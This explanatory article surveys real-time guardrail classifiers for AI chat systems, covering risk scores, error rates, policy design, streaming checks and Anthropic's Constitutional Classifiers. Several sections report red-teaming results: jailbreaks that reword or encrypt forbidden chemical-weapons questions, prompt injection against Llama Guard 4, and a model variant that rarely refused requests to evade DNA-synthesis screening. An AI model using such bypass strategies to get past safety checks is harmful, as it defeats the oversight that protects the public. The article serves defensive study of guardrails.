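# Real-time guardrail models with adjustable risk thresholds

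## What a guardrail model is and what it adds

A guardrail model is a machine-learning model that checks conversations between users and another AI model, the base model, as they happen. It reads the user's prompt, the base model's reply or both, and produces a risk score, a number that rises with the likelihood or severity of harm. When the score reaches a set threshold, the system intervenes, most simply by withholding the reply. A developer can change the threshold without retraining a model, and can use different thresholds for different products, users or conversations.

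Developers use guardrail models against content ranging from harassment to instructions for chemical weapons. Most of these models are fairly small language models. Turing Post, in an overview of what it calls guardian models, gives a usual size of 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The term "guardrail" on its own also covers keyword lists and hand-written rules.

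### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant how to purify a toxic compound. The application sends the prompt to the guardrail model first. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works in Meta's guardrail of the same name. The model receives a written list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's. It answers "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories that the text violates. The risk score comes from the probability that the model assigns to that first word. Because the score is continuous, the developer can set the threshold at any value.

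If the score is below the threshold, the base model starts to write. Chat products show a reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a check that waits for the last word comes too late or delays the whole reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second classifier that gives a new score at every token. Each score estimates, from the text so far, whether the full reply will be harmful. The system stops the reply as soon as one score exceeds the threshold; otherwise, the user receives all of it. A stop is final, so Sharma and colleagues gradually shifted the training towards the highest score so far, which determines whether the system stops a reply in use.

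Besides stopping a reply, a system can send the request to a reviewer or act against the account, as OpenAI's moderation guide suggests. The software around the guardrail has to carry out whichever response is chosen promptly. In one test of Sharma and colleagues' system, a coding error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the reply, which made it seem that a participant had beaten the classifiers altogether.

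### Counting the mistakes

A guardrail model makes a false positive when it flags a harmless exchange and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. How many of each it makes depends on the base rate, the share of traffic that is harmful, which is usually tiny for any one kind of harm. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, sampled prompts from OpenAI's users and found self-harm in 0.04% of them and threatening hate in 0.017%.

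The table shows results for a hypothetical guardrail on 100,000 exchanges, using the first of those base rates. The guardrail catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 36 | 4 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Harmless | 1,000 (false positives) | 98,960 | 99,960 |
| Total | 1,036 | 98,964 | 100,000 |

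The flag rate, the share of all traffic that the guardrail flags, is 1.04%, about 26 times the base rate. Only 36 of the 1,036 flags are correct, so 97% of flags are wrong, even though the guardrail wrongly flags only 1% of harmless traffic. Either percentage could truthfully be called its error rate, so an error rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

Real guardrails can do worse than the invented one. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety checks on reasoning models, PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.11% of safe ones, and it was one of the better-balanced guardrails. These rates may not carry over to a product, because benchmark prompts are not a sample of ordinary traffic. If the 9.11% rate did carry over, the guardrail would flag about 9,100 of the harmless exchanges in the table.

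A guardrail can also send an action to a human for review instead of blocking it, and whether that counts as a miss depends on whether a human is really there to look. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested several checks on actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. One check returned "review" on 47 of the 560 actions that it should have blocked. Switching between counting "review" as a catch and counting it as a miss reversed five of the study's conclusions.

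### From moderation tools to guardrails

Guardrail models grew out of tools for moderating online content. In August 2022 OpenAI opened a free Moderation endpoint, a service that checks text for sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) offered it to developers as a substitute for their own classifiers, but only for traffic from OpenAI's models. A later version, described in OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, builds on GPT-4o and also checks images. Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. Inan and colleagues thought the existing moderation tools were a poor fit for conversations with an AI because they didn't distinguish a user's requests from an assistant's responses, each enforced one fixed policy, customers couldn't retrain them, and the underlying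 models were small. Meta published Llama Guard's weights (its learned parameters) and let developers write their own policy into its prompt.

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, had the narrower aim of stopping universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a dangerous field. Language models generate training examples from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, but used 23.7% more compute and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues composed the attacks from known jailbreak techniques, aimed them at ten questions about chemical weapons, and kept only those that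 worked against a model without safety training, so the 86% doesn't measure how often ordinary misuse succeeds. The 0.38 points represent about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and the increase was more noticeable among questions about chemistry. Later versions reduced the extra compute to roughly 1% and refusals to 0.05% of harmless queries.

### Why the base model's own refusals are not enough

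One reason to add a guardrail model is that it can block attacks that get past the refusal training developers already give commercial base models. Sharma and colleagues ran a red-teaming exercise, a paid attempt to break the system, in which about 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours attacking a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then replayed a sample of the attacks against different set-ups and counted an attack as successful if it drew out at least half the detail of an unrestricted answer. About 16% of the attacks succeeded against a model with no refusal training, compared with about 14% against a model with it. The success rate was 2% with an input classifier and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers.

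The first two figures are low because the participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards, leaving few cues to trigger a trained refusal. The prototype was also far too strict for any real product, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site. An improved version had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% and stopped even more of the same attacks, but nobody had designed those attacks to beat it. No participant in the exercise found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic's later account counts one from a bug-bounty programme.

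A model's refusal training can also weaken from one version to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026) tested OpenAI's model on requests for help evading the screening that guards commercial DNA synthesis. With the outside biology classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. With the production safeguards on, the system blocked all of them, almost entirely because of the outside layer. OpenAI then supplied a variant that again refused every request without the classifiers. SecureBio still considers the model's own refusals important, because a jailbreak may bypass the classifiers and a developer may switch them off for trusted customers.

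An outside layer is also much easier to change. Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues point out in *Foundation Models as Guardrails* that a developer can update or replace it without retraining the base model, and *SoK* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreak guardrails, adds that the base model keeps its abilities. A developer can add a rule to Llama Guard by adding a line to its prompt. Adding one to Constitutional Classifiers means adding a line to the constitution and retraining the classifiers, but not the base model.

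The guardrail also has only one task, classification, whereas a base model has to be helpful and careful in the same reply. Sharma and colleagues note that specialising a model in this way can greatly reduce the computing it needs. A simpler alternative is to add safety instructions to the base model's system prompt, the developer's general instructions to the model. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) compares the two approaches on six models acting as agents. The guardrail helped more than the safety instructions for all six, by 5.3 points for Claude Opus 4.5, but it corrected only 30 of the 151 scenarios that Opus had failed in one set-up.

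Having only one task also does not make a small model more capable. If the base model can decode a cipher and the guardrail cannot, the guardrail is scoring text it cannot interpret. When the attacks in *TRACE* encrypted the instruction, PolyGuard-8B's F1 score on final replies dropped to 29.89%. F1 accounts for both missed harm and wrongful flags, and a perfect classifier scores 100%.

### What "independent" can mean

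Developers often describe guardrails as independent of the base model. "Independent" can refer to several properties, and few systems have all of them.

The easiest form of separation to check is whether a guardrail model has its own weights. Llama Guard has its own 7 billion parameters and can guard a base model from any company, but Meta built it from Llama 2. Turing Post describes how Meta later made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, so a developer who uses it to guard Scout is relying on a close relative of the base model. Anthropic fine-tuned the classifiers in its red-teaming exercise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used them to guard the same model. Its later system includes a probe, a very small classifier that reads the base model's internal activations and cannot run without them.

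The training data overlap as well. Inan and colleagues took Llama Guard's prompts from an Anthropic dataset, had an internal Llama model write the replies, and had people on Meta's red team label the pairs. The replies therefore came from the same family of models that Llama Guard was likely to guard.

A guardrail model also adds independence from the user. A base model is supposed to do what the user asks, and to stay in character if the developer has given it a persona. The guardrail model is supposed to classify the same text, not follow instructions in it. Llama Guard's template, for example, places the conversation between markers as the text to be classified. But a guardrail model is still a language model reading text that an attacker may have written, and Turing Post lists prompt injection (instructions hidden in such text) among the things that can trick Llama Guard 4.

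For safety the property that matters most is separate errors, and separate weights do not guarantee it. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful cases, and do so independently, together they miss 1%. Yang tested this multiplication on the 560 agent actions. Two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% should have missed 1.1% together, and they missed 5.2%. One judge combined with a layer of pattern-matching rules, which alone missed 13.4%, came out at 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

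*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*,

where *P* is the joint miss rate and *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. Two layers with independent errors give *n* = 2. The two judges work out at about 1.3, and the rules with one judge at about 2.1.

Judges from different companies also made some of the same errors. Yang estimates that 31.8% to 61.8% of this overlap, depending on the method, arises because certain cases are hard for every judge. Making a layer more accurate did not necessarily help either. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught no more of the actions that three judges together had let through.

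These measurements cover one check stacked on another, without an attacker who adapts to the checks, so they do not give the joint miss rate of a guardrail and a base model's own refusals. They are a good reason not to calculate that rate by multiplying the separate miss rates. Rules do not work everywhere, since the rule layer missed 52.9% of a set of cases outside the domain of the default rules. Checks that share machinery can also make different mistakes. Anthropic's probe works entirely from the base model's own computation, yet in Anthropic's testing the probe and the separate classifier each picked up things that the other missed.

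## Writing the policy and choosing a model to enforce it

A guardrail model needs a policy that defines what to flag. "Block dangerous hacking requests" is too vague, because attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques. A usable policy sorts specific activities into categories and assigns a decision to each category.

### Four categories for cybersecurity

Anthropic trains the classifiers that guard its model Claude Fable 5 to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity request.

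| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; evading antivirus software; moving stolen data out of a network | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to assess its security); writing exploits; escaping from a virtual machine | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many, block a large fraction |
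| Benign | Debugging; installing patches; reverse-engineering malware | Allow |

Anthropic's test for prohibiting a use is whether it helps attackers far more than it helps defenders. Some prohibited uses fit this test imperfectly. Defenders regularly practise evasion and data exfiltration, for example, but Anthropic prohibits both because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

Security professionals make high-risk dual-use requests in their ordinary work. Whether such a request is legitimate depends on who is asking and who gave them permission, and the text of the request rarely proves either. Anthropic expects to block these requests until it can better limit access to people it knows are trustworthy. Low-risk activities tend to be defensive, and Anthropic blocks many of them only as a safety margin, losing some probably harmless content so that less high-risk content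 slips through.

Fixing a known software vulnerability is benign, and finding one that other models or tools can already find is low-risk. Finding one that other widely available models cannot find is high-risk, and so is turning any vulnerability into a working exploit. The boundary between low-risk and high-risk discovery will move as other models improve, even if nobody edits the policy. It is also hard for a classifier to apply, because the classifier has to judge from a conversation how difficult a bug is to find.

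The policy also lists what these classifiers should ignore, including fraud without a hacking element, cheating in games and solving captchas. Separate classifiers cover some of these.

### From written rules to training examples

To turn a written policy into a classifier, Sharma and colleagues began with a constitution that listed both harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories included acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals, while the harmless ones included listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. They found the harmless categories essential for limiting wrongful refusals. Without them, a classifier could learn to flag chemistry in general.

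The researchers then used a language model without safety training to write requests covering every category, and to write both harmful and harmless replies to each request. Another model removed any accidental refusals. They created more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. These changes preserve the meaning, so each new version can keep its label. They also used a language model to generate new attacks, including some spread over several turns, from descriptions of old ones. To limit false positives, they added a large pool of harmless text from contractors.

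They fine-tuned language models on the result. For the classifier that scores a reply at every token, the quantity to minimise was

*L* = *λ L*<sub>NTP</sub> + Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *L*<sub>BCE</sub>(*y*, *p*<sub>*t*</sub>).

Here *y* is the label of the whole reply and *p*<sub>*t*</sub> is the classifier's estimate after *t* tokens. *L*<sub>BCE</sub>, binary cross-entropy, grows as the estimate moves away from the label. Summing it over all positions trains the classifier to recognise a harmful reply early. *L*<sub>NTP</sub> is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and *λ* sets its weight.

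People still need to check whether the synthetic labels match the policy. For *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) had language models write and label tens of thousands of conversations, each paired with a set of rules. They tuned the process over four rounds, checking 40 examples by hand each time, until people agreed with at least 90% of the labels. In a later check of 743 examples, chosen to be harder than average, annotators agreed with 92.6% of the labels. For *SafePyramid*, a benchmark of 1,000 conversations, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) had experts in each domain review a random sample, and the experts agreed with more than 90% of the models' labels.

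Both teams also discarded ambiguous material. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) dropped the examples whose new label contradicted the one in the original dataset, about 10% of the data. This makes training more stable, but it also removes many of the cases people disagree on, which users will still send.

### Guardrails with a fixed list of harms

The simplest guardrail to adopt comes with its categories already trained in. Llama Guard 4, Meta's latest version, has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor. It takes as input a prompt, with or without images, or a prompt and its reply, and its output has the same form as the original Llama Guard's. Its model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, lists 14 categories, of which 13 follow a standard list from the industry group MLCommons and one covers abuse of code interpreters.

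On Meta's own test of English replies, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones, for an F1 score of 61%, 8 points higher than Llama Guard 3's. Across seven other languages, it caught only 43% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless ones. But on public benchmarks, Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3. Lin and colleagues measured an average F1 on prompts of 68.1% for Llama Guard 4 and 73.6% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) reported a similar gap, 72.4% against 76.2%, on a smaller set of English benchmarks.

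Both of those teams were promoting their own guardrails. Meta leaves rival models out of its model card because they usually follow a different policy from the one Llama Guard was trained on. For the same reason, Meta's figures are a poor guide to how Llama Guard will perform in a product whose operator defines harm differently from the MLCommons list.

An operator can try to close the gap by rewriting the category descriptions in the prompt, as Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains, but a model trained on one list may not follow another. When Hoover and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 custom rules through an added category called "Policy Violations", its F1 was 13.1%. *SingGuard* (2026) offers a possible explanation: a guardrail trained on fixed labels often learns a shortcut from how content looks to its label, and a new policy in the prompt does not remove that shortcut.

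### Guardrails that read the policy at run time

*SingGuard* trains a model to follow the policy it is given by showing it the same content under different policies and recomputing the correct label for each. Memorising which content is usually bad doesn't work, because the correct label depends on the policy.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters, is built to classify text against a policy the developer writes. The developer puts the policy in the system message and the text in the user message. The model first reasons about the policy, at low, medium or high effort, then answers in the format the policy specifies, such as a single digit or a label with the rule number and a short rationale.

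OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 82.9% for both models on the company's 2022 moderation dataset. In a harder internal test, the models labelled each text under several policies at once, and a single wrong label counted as a failure. The larger model passed on 46.3% of texts, the smaller on 43.6%, and GPT-5 Thinking on 43.2%. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.

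DynaGuard is much smaller and comes in sizes of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It reads a list of rules and a conversation and returns pass or fail. The developer can ask for reasoning before the verdict, an explanation after it, or neither. On the benchmark that Hoover and colleagues built for it, the 8-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 73.1% with reasoning and 72.5% without, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o mini.

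Zhang and colleagues found much weaker results on policies that resemble real rulebooks. In *SafePyramid*, a model reads a policy and must name every rule that the conversation breaks, usually about six. The simplest policies contain 16 independent rules on average. The next level adds exceptions, which waive other rules in certain circumstances, and conditions, which tighten them. The hardest level expresses everything in invented terms, so the model cannot rely on prior knowledge of safety. The table gives the share of cases in which a model named exactly the right rules.

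| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

This is stricter than most guardrails need, since finding one broken rule is enough to block a reply. Even so, the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% suggests that pasting a long policy with exceptions into a prompt is risky. Checking one rule at a time restores most of the accuracy, but the second level averages almost 29 rules, so each conversation would need about 29 checks. In the one-rule test, *SafePyramid* also supplied the relevant exceptions with each rule, so someone would have to match exceptions to rules first.

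Zhang and colleagues traced many mistakes to surface cues. GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged a chatbot for a statement that the chatbot had denied or only attributed to someone else. When a rule had an exception, models often applied it because one phrase resembled the exception, and missed context showing that it did not apply.

### Guardrails that return a category, a confidence and an explanation

Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard checks a prompt, a reply or both against a built-in list of 28 harms. It comes in sizes of 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and only the larger model also accepts optional rules at run time. The first output token is a code for the most relevant category, and that token's probability serves as the confidence. The system can stop there or let the model write an explanation for a reviewer.

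Each category *c* can have its own threshold *τ*<sub>*c*</sub>, so an operator can be strict about weapons and lenient about insults. If the model chooses category *c* with confidence *s*<sub>*c*</sub>, the system flags the text when *s*<sub>*c*</sub> ≥ *τ*<sub>*c*</sub>.

A reviewer can use the model's explanation to spot a rule that is too broad, as in one of Lin and colleagues' examples. They gave the model an e-commerce rule against prohibited goods, including hunting tools. A user then asked for selling points for a mousetrap that could also catch weasels. The model flagged the request with a confidence of 0.67 and explained that selling traps for wild animals might break wildlife laws. However, the explanation comes after the verdict, so it cannot correct a wrong verdict, and it may not describe what produced the label.

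In Lin and colleagues' tests, the larger YuFeng-XGuard model had an average F1 of 82.8% on prompts and 85.7% on replies, and the small one came within a point of both. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 77.2% and 81.8%. Much of its shortfall on prompts comes from one benchmark of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, where it scored 5.8% and the larger YuFeng-XGuard model scored 41.9%. Without that benchmark, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b would average 85.2% on prompts and the larger YuFeng-XGuard model 87.3%. YuFeng-XGuard also had an advantage on another benchmark, S-Eval, because its category list and part of its training data come from the same source as S-Eval.

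To train YuFeng-XGuard to follow new rules, Lin and colleagues had a larger model write rules that either kept or reversed the original verdict on a text. The larger model then judged the text again using only the new rules, and a separate verifier discarded inconsistent results. YuFeng-XGuard reached an F1 of 91% on a newly added e-commerce category, but only 75% when the rules widened or narrowed an existing category, where about a third of its flags were wrong.

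### Which kind suits which product

| | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard | DynaGuard | YuFeng-XGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 12 billion | 20 or 120 billion | 1.7, 4 or 8 billion | 0.6 or 8 billion |
| Policy | 14 trained categories, editable text | Written by the operator | Written by the operator | 28 trained categories, plus new rules in the 8-billion version |
| Output | Safe or unsafe, with categories | Any format the policy sets | Pass or fail, optional explanation | Category, confidence, optional explanation |
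| Text written before the verdict | None | Reasoning | Reasoning, if requested | None |
| Average F1 on prompts / replies, as measured by Lin and colleagues | 68.1% / 67.9% | 77.2% / 81.8% (20 billion) | Not tested | 82.8% / 85.7% (8 billion) |

Delay depends heavily on how much text the model writes before its verdict. Meta's model card and OpenAI's technical report give no delay in milliseconds, but measurements of other guardrails indicate the scale. Wang and Li compressed a 14-billion-parameter guardrail that gives its verdict in its first token, and 95% of its checks finished within 275 milliseconds. *RealGuard* (2026) describes models of 1 to 8 billion parameters that reason in internal vectors instead of words and decide in 27 to 57 milliseconds. That was 12.6 to 15.7 times faster than GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, so GuardReasoner must have taken between 0.3 and 0.9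 seconds. The two studies may have used different hardware, so the only fair comparison is between *RealGuard*'s models and GuardReasoner.

Written reasoning is worth this delay mainly when rules interact. Reasoning added only 0.6 points to DynaGuard's score on its own benchmark. In a trial version of YuFeng-XGuard trained only on labelled examples, accuracy fell slightly when the model explained its decision first. Zhang and colleagues found that raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the maximum made little difference when rules were independent, but added 5.5 points when rules had exceptions and 14.5 when they used invented terms.

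A fixed list of categories suits a product with heavy traffic, little tolerance for delay and a policy close to the standard categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a run-time policy when the domain is nuanced, labelled examples are scarce and good labels matter more than speed. A model like YuFeng-XGuard is a reasonable middle choice when most of the policy is standard and the operator wants separate thresholds or an explanation for reviewers. A team can also start with a run-time policy while its rules are still changing, collect labelled examples, and train a faster classifier once the rules settle.

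OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends writing a run-time policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for both violating and acceptable content, and four to six short examples near the boundary. Early testing suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can handle about 10,000. The guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes precedence in a conflict and how to treat unclear cases.

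### A policy for a pharmacy assistant

Suppose an online pharmacy wants a guardrail for the prompts that customers send to its chat assistant. A short policy could read:

> **Instructions.** Label the customer's latest message 0 (allow), 1 (block) or 2 (unclear). Return only the digit.
>
> **Definitions.** "Misuse" means taking a medicine to get high or to cause injury, or giving it to someone without their knowledge.
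>
> **Block.** Requests to get a prescription medicine without a prescription, to alter a prescription, or to misuse a medicine.
>
> **Allow.** Questions about normal doses, side effects, interactions, missed doses and storage.
>
> **Priority.** Always allow a message that reports an overdose or poisoning that has already happened. Block any other message that fits both lists.

The examples are still missing. Classifying a few requests by hand helps to find good ones.

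| Request | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" | 0 | A question about interactions |
| "Which site sells tramadol without a prescription?" | 1 | Seeks a prescription medicine without a prescription |
| "My toddler just swallowed some of my iron tablets. What do I do?" | 0 | Reports a poisoning that has already happened |
| "How much cough syrup do I need to get high?" | 1 | Misuse, although it is phrased as a question about a dose |
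| "How many paracetamol tablets at once would be dangerous?" | Disputed | The purpose is unclear |

One annotator could reasonably label the last request 0. The customer may have taken two cold remedies that both contain paracetamol, and the leaflet in the box states the maximum dose. Another could label it 1, because someone planning to hurt themselves might send the same message. The policy defines misuse by its purpose, and this message doesn't state one. A third might choose 2, but the policy doesn't explain what counts as unclear.

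If the pharmacy discarded the example, as the dataset builders did, it would have no rule for a message it is bound to receive. It could instead add a line to its policy: "Label 2 any question about a dangerous amount that gives no reason for asking." The system could respond to messages labeled 2 with the maximum dose from the leaflet and a crisis line, so that neither customer gets only a refusal. The request then belongs in the policy as a boundary example.

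Llama Guard 4's standard list includes "Specialized Advice", which covers medical advice, so it might flag a correct answer to the ibuprofen question. The pharmacy would have to remove or rewrite that category. YuFeng-XGuard has a similar category, and Lin and colleagues give a sample rule that narrows it to text encouraging people to buy prescription drugs through unofficial channels. However, narrowing a category is one of the changes that the model handles less reliably. gpt-oss-safeguard could use the policy as written but would take longer to respond. With any of the three, the pharmacy should test the poisoning exception on many differently worded messages, because guardrails are known to handle exceptions poorly and wrongly blocking such a message could delay emergency advice.

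## Deciding what the guardrail reads

The pharmacy's policy covers only what customers write. A guardrail that enforces it would block a request for tramadol without a prescription, but it would not stop the assistant from answering the ibuprofen question with a dangerous dose. To catch that mistake, the guardrail has to read the reply. The developer must also decide whether it reads the reply alone or with the prompt, and whether it waits until the reply is complete. A developer who runs the base model can also let the guardrail read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token.

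| What the guardrail reads | When it can first act | What it can miss | Delay for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Before the reply starts | Harm that appears only in the reply | One check before the first word, unless the base model starts at the same time |
| The finished reply | After the last word | Harm that depends on the prompt | The whole writing time, if the system holds the reply back |
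| The reply as it streams | Partway through | Harm that depends on the prompt or on text still to come | A short check per token or sentence, partly hidden behind the writing |
| Prompt and reply together | Before the reply, then partway through | Harm that the guardrail model is too weak to recognise | As for streaming, with more text to process |
| The base model's activations | At any token of the prompt or reply | Harm that leaves no clear trace in the activations | Little computation, but some coordination with the base model |

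### Prompts and finished replies

Only a prompt check can stop a harmful exchange before the base model has written anything. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt checks for cyberattack requests, and Google has used the findings in detectors for its public Gemini products.

A prompt check has to predict the reply, and the same dual-use request may lead to a refusal, a general explanation or a working exploit. Labels are also less consistent across public test sets for prompts than for replies, probably because borderline prompts are labelled harmful in themselves in some sets, while in others the judgement depends on the reply.

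Checking the finished reply removes the guesswork, but in a chat product the check comes late. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) simulated replies averaging 160 tokens, with a guardrail that takes 36 milliseconds per check. One check at the end adds only 36 milliseconds. But at 40 tokens a second the reply takes four seconds to write, and if it has to pass the check before being shown, the user sees nothing during that time. The base model also wastes computation on replies that the system will block. Stopping early saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe reply, depending on the benchmark.

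### Checking a reply while it streams

SentGuard checks one sentence at a time. The system holds each new sentence in a buffer, and the guardrail checks the text so far while the base model writes the next sentence. The user sees a sentence only after it has passed.

Checking each sentence while the base model writes the next one greatly reduces the delay. If the model paused for each of the 16 checks in an average reply, they would add 576 milliseconds. With the overlap, they add only 36 milliseconds, because only the last check runs after the model has finished writing. This works as long as writing a sentence takes longer than checking one. At 160 tokens a second, a ten-token sentence takes 62.5 milliseconds to write, which is longer than the 36-millisecond check. At 320 tokens a second, writing takes less time than checking, and the added delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. These totals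 exclude the time the user waits for the model to finish the first sentence.

Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team, classifies text at every token. It is a separate language model with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen attached two small classifiers to its final layer, one for the prompt and one for the reply. Each labels the text up to that point as safe, controversial or unsafe. The model stores its computations for earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole reply for each new token. It flags a reply only when two tokens in a row get a bad label, so one misclassified token doesn't stop a conversation.

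To train a model like this, the developer needs to know where in a reply the harm begins, but most datasets label only whole replies. Qwen therefore cut each unsafe reply off at every token and had several language models continue from there. A token counted as unsafe if at least 85% of the continuations turned out unsafe or controversial and a judge model agreed that the text so far was already unsafe. The judge is necessary because a language model can continue an innocent opening in a harmful way.

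In 813 replies where people had marked the first unsafe sentence, Qwen3Guard-Stream raised its first flag within that sentence nearly 86% of the time. Detection was harder in replies that included the base model's reasoning, where Qwen3Guard-Stream detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 cases. Judging early lowers accuracy somewhat overall, and the streaming model's F1 is around two points below that of the Qwen3Guard version that reads finished replies.

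Yu and colleagues argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions. Across their five benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, which checks each token, caught an average of 69.6% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 9.3% of safe ones at some point. Their own model, SentGuard, which checks whole sentences, caught 90.5% and wrongly flagged 7.4%. Part of the gap comes from a benchmark they built with the same method as SentGuard's training data. Without that benchmark, the detection rates are 77.8% for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 90.7% for SentGuard. The difference may also have more to do with training than with checking whole sentences. When they trained SentGuard only on complete replies, its detection rate within two sentences fell from 88.7% to 61.3% on one outside benchmark.

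A developer should therefore test a guardrail built for finished replies before running it on partial ones. On Yu and colleagues' own benchmark, the finished-reply version of Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 45.4% of safe replies at some point, compared with 12.6% for the streaming version. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 59.4%.

Streaming also gives a guardrail many chances to be wrong. Suppose that each check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless reply, and that errors are independent. The guardrail would wrongly stop 1.6% of harmless replies if it ran 16 checks, one per sentence, and 39% if it ran 500, one per token. Errors on neighbouring tokens are usually correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but the error rate per token is still a poor guide to how often users will lose a reply. The share of complete, harmless replies in which any check raises a flag measures this directly.

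### Constitutional Classifiers++: from separate checks to an exchange classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) is useful for comparing these options because it describes four designs that Anthropic red-teamed in turn for its second generation of classifiers. All four are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red-teamers looked for a single attack strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The team counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

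The starting point was an updated version of the 2025 system, which checked prompts and replies separately. One classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, read the prompt. A smaller one read the reply as it streamed, without the prompt. In about 695,000 queries, red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, four of which let them get answers to all eight questions. Some of the harm could be recognized only by reading the prompt and reply together, which neither classifier did.

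The attacks made the base model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The team was not much reassured, because the gap between the two scores suggests that an attacker could find a method that reduces capability even less.

The second design replaced both checks with an exchange classifier, which judges a reply together with the prompt that produced it. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the reply in batches of tokens as the base model writes, with the prompt still in its input. The team did not have to train a new model, because the existing prompt classifier worked well on whole exchanges.

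Red-teamers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in about 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier. Only one of the two vulnerabilities could be used to get answers to all eight questions, and the person who found it reported spending 100 hours, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four found earlier. However, the new design used 50% more compute than the separate checks, because a Haiku-sized model replaced the smaller one that had read replies.

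### Adding a cascade

The team built a cascade to reduce computation. A lightweight classifier scores every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which makes the decision. A false positive at the first stage adds a little computation but doesn't cause a refusal, so the developer can set the first threshold low.

The first-stage model cost about a third as much to run as the second, and the second stage processed about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on everything costs 1, the cascade costs about

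1/3 + 1/10 ≈ 0.43.

The first stage accounts for 77% of that. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but only part of this reduction came from the cascade. The team had also switched to a newer second-stage model, which alone cut compute by a factor of three.

Robustness hardly changed. Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in about 569,000 queries, and none worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, but this took substantial effort and automated tools.

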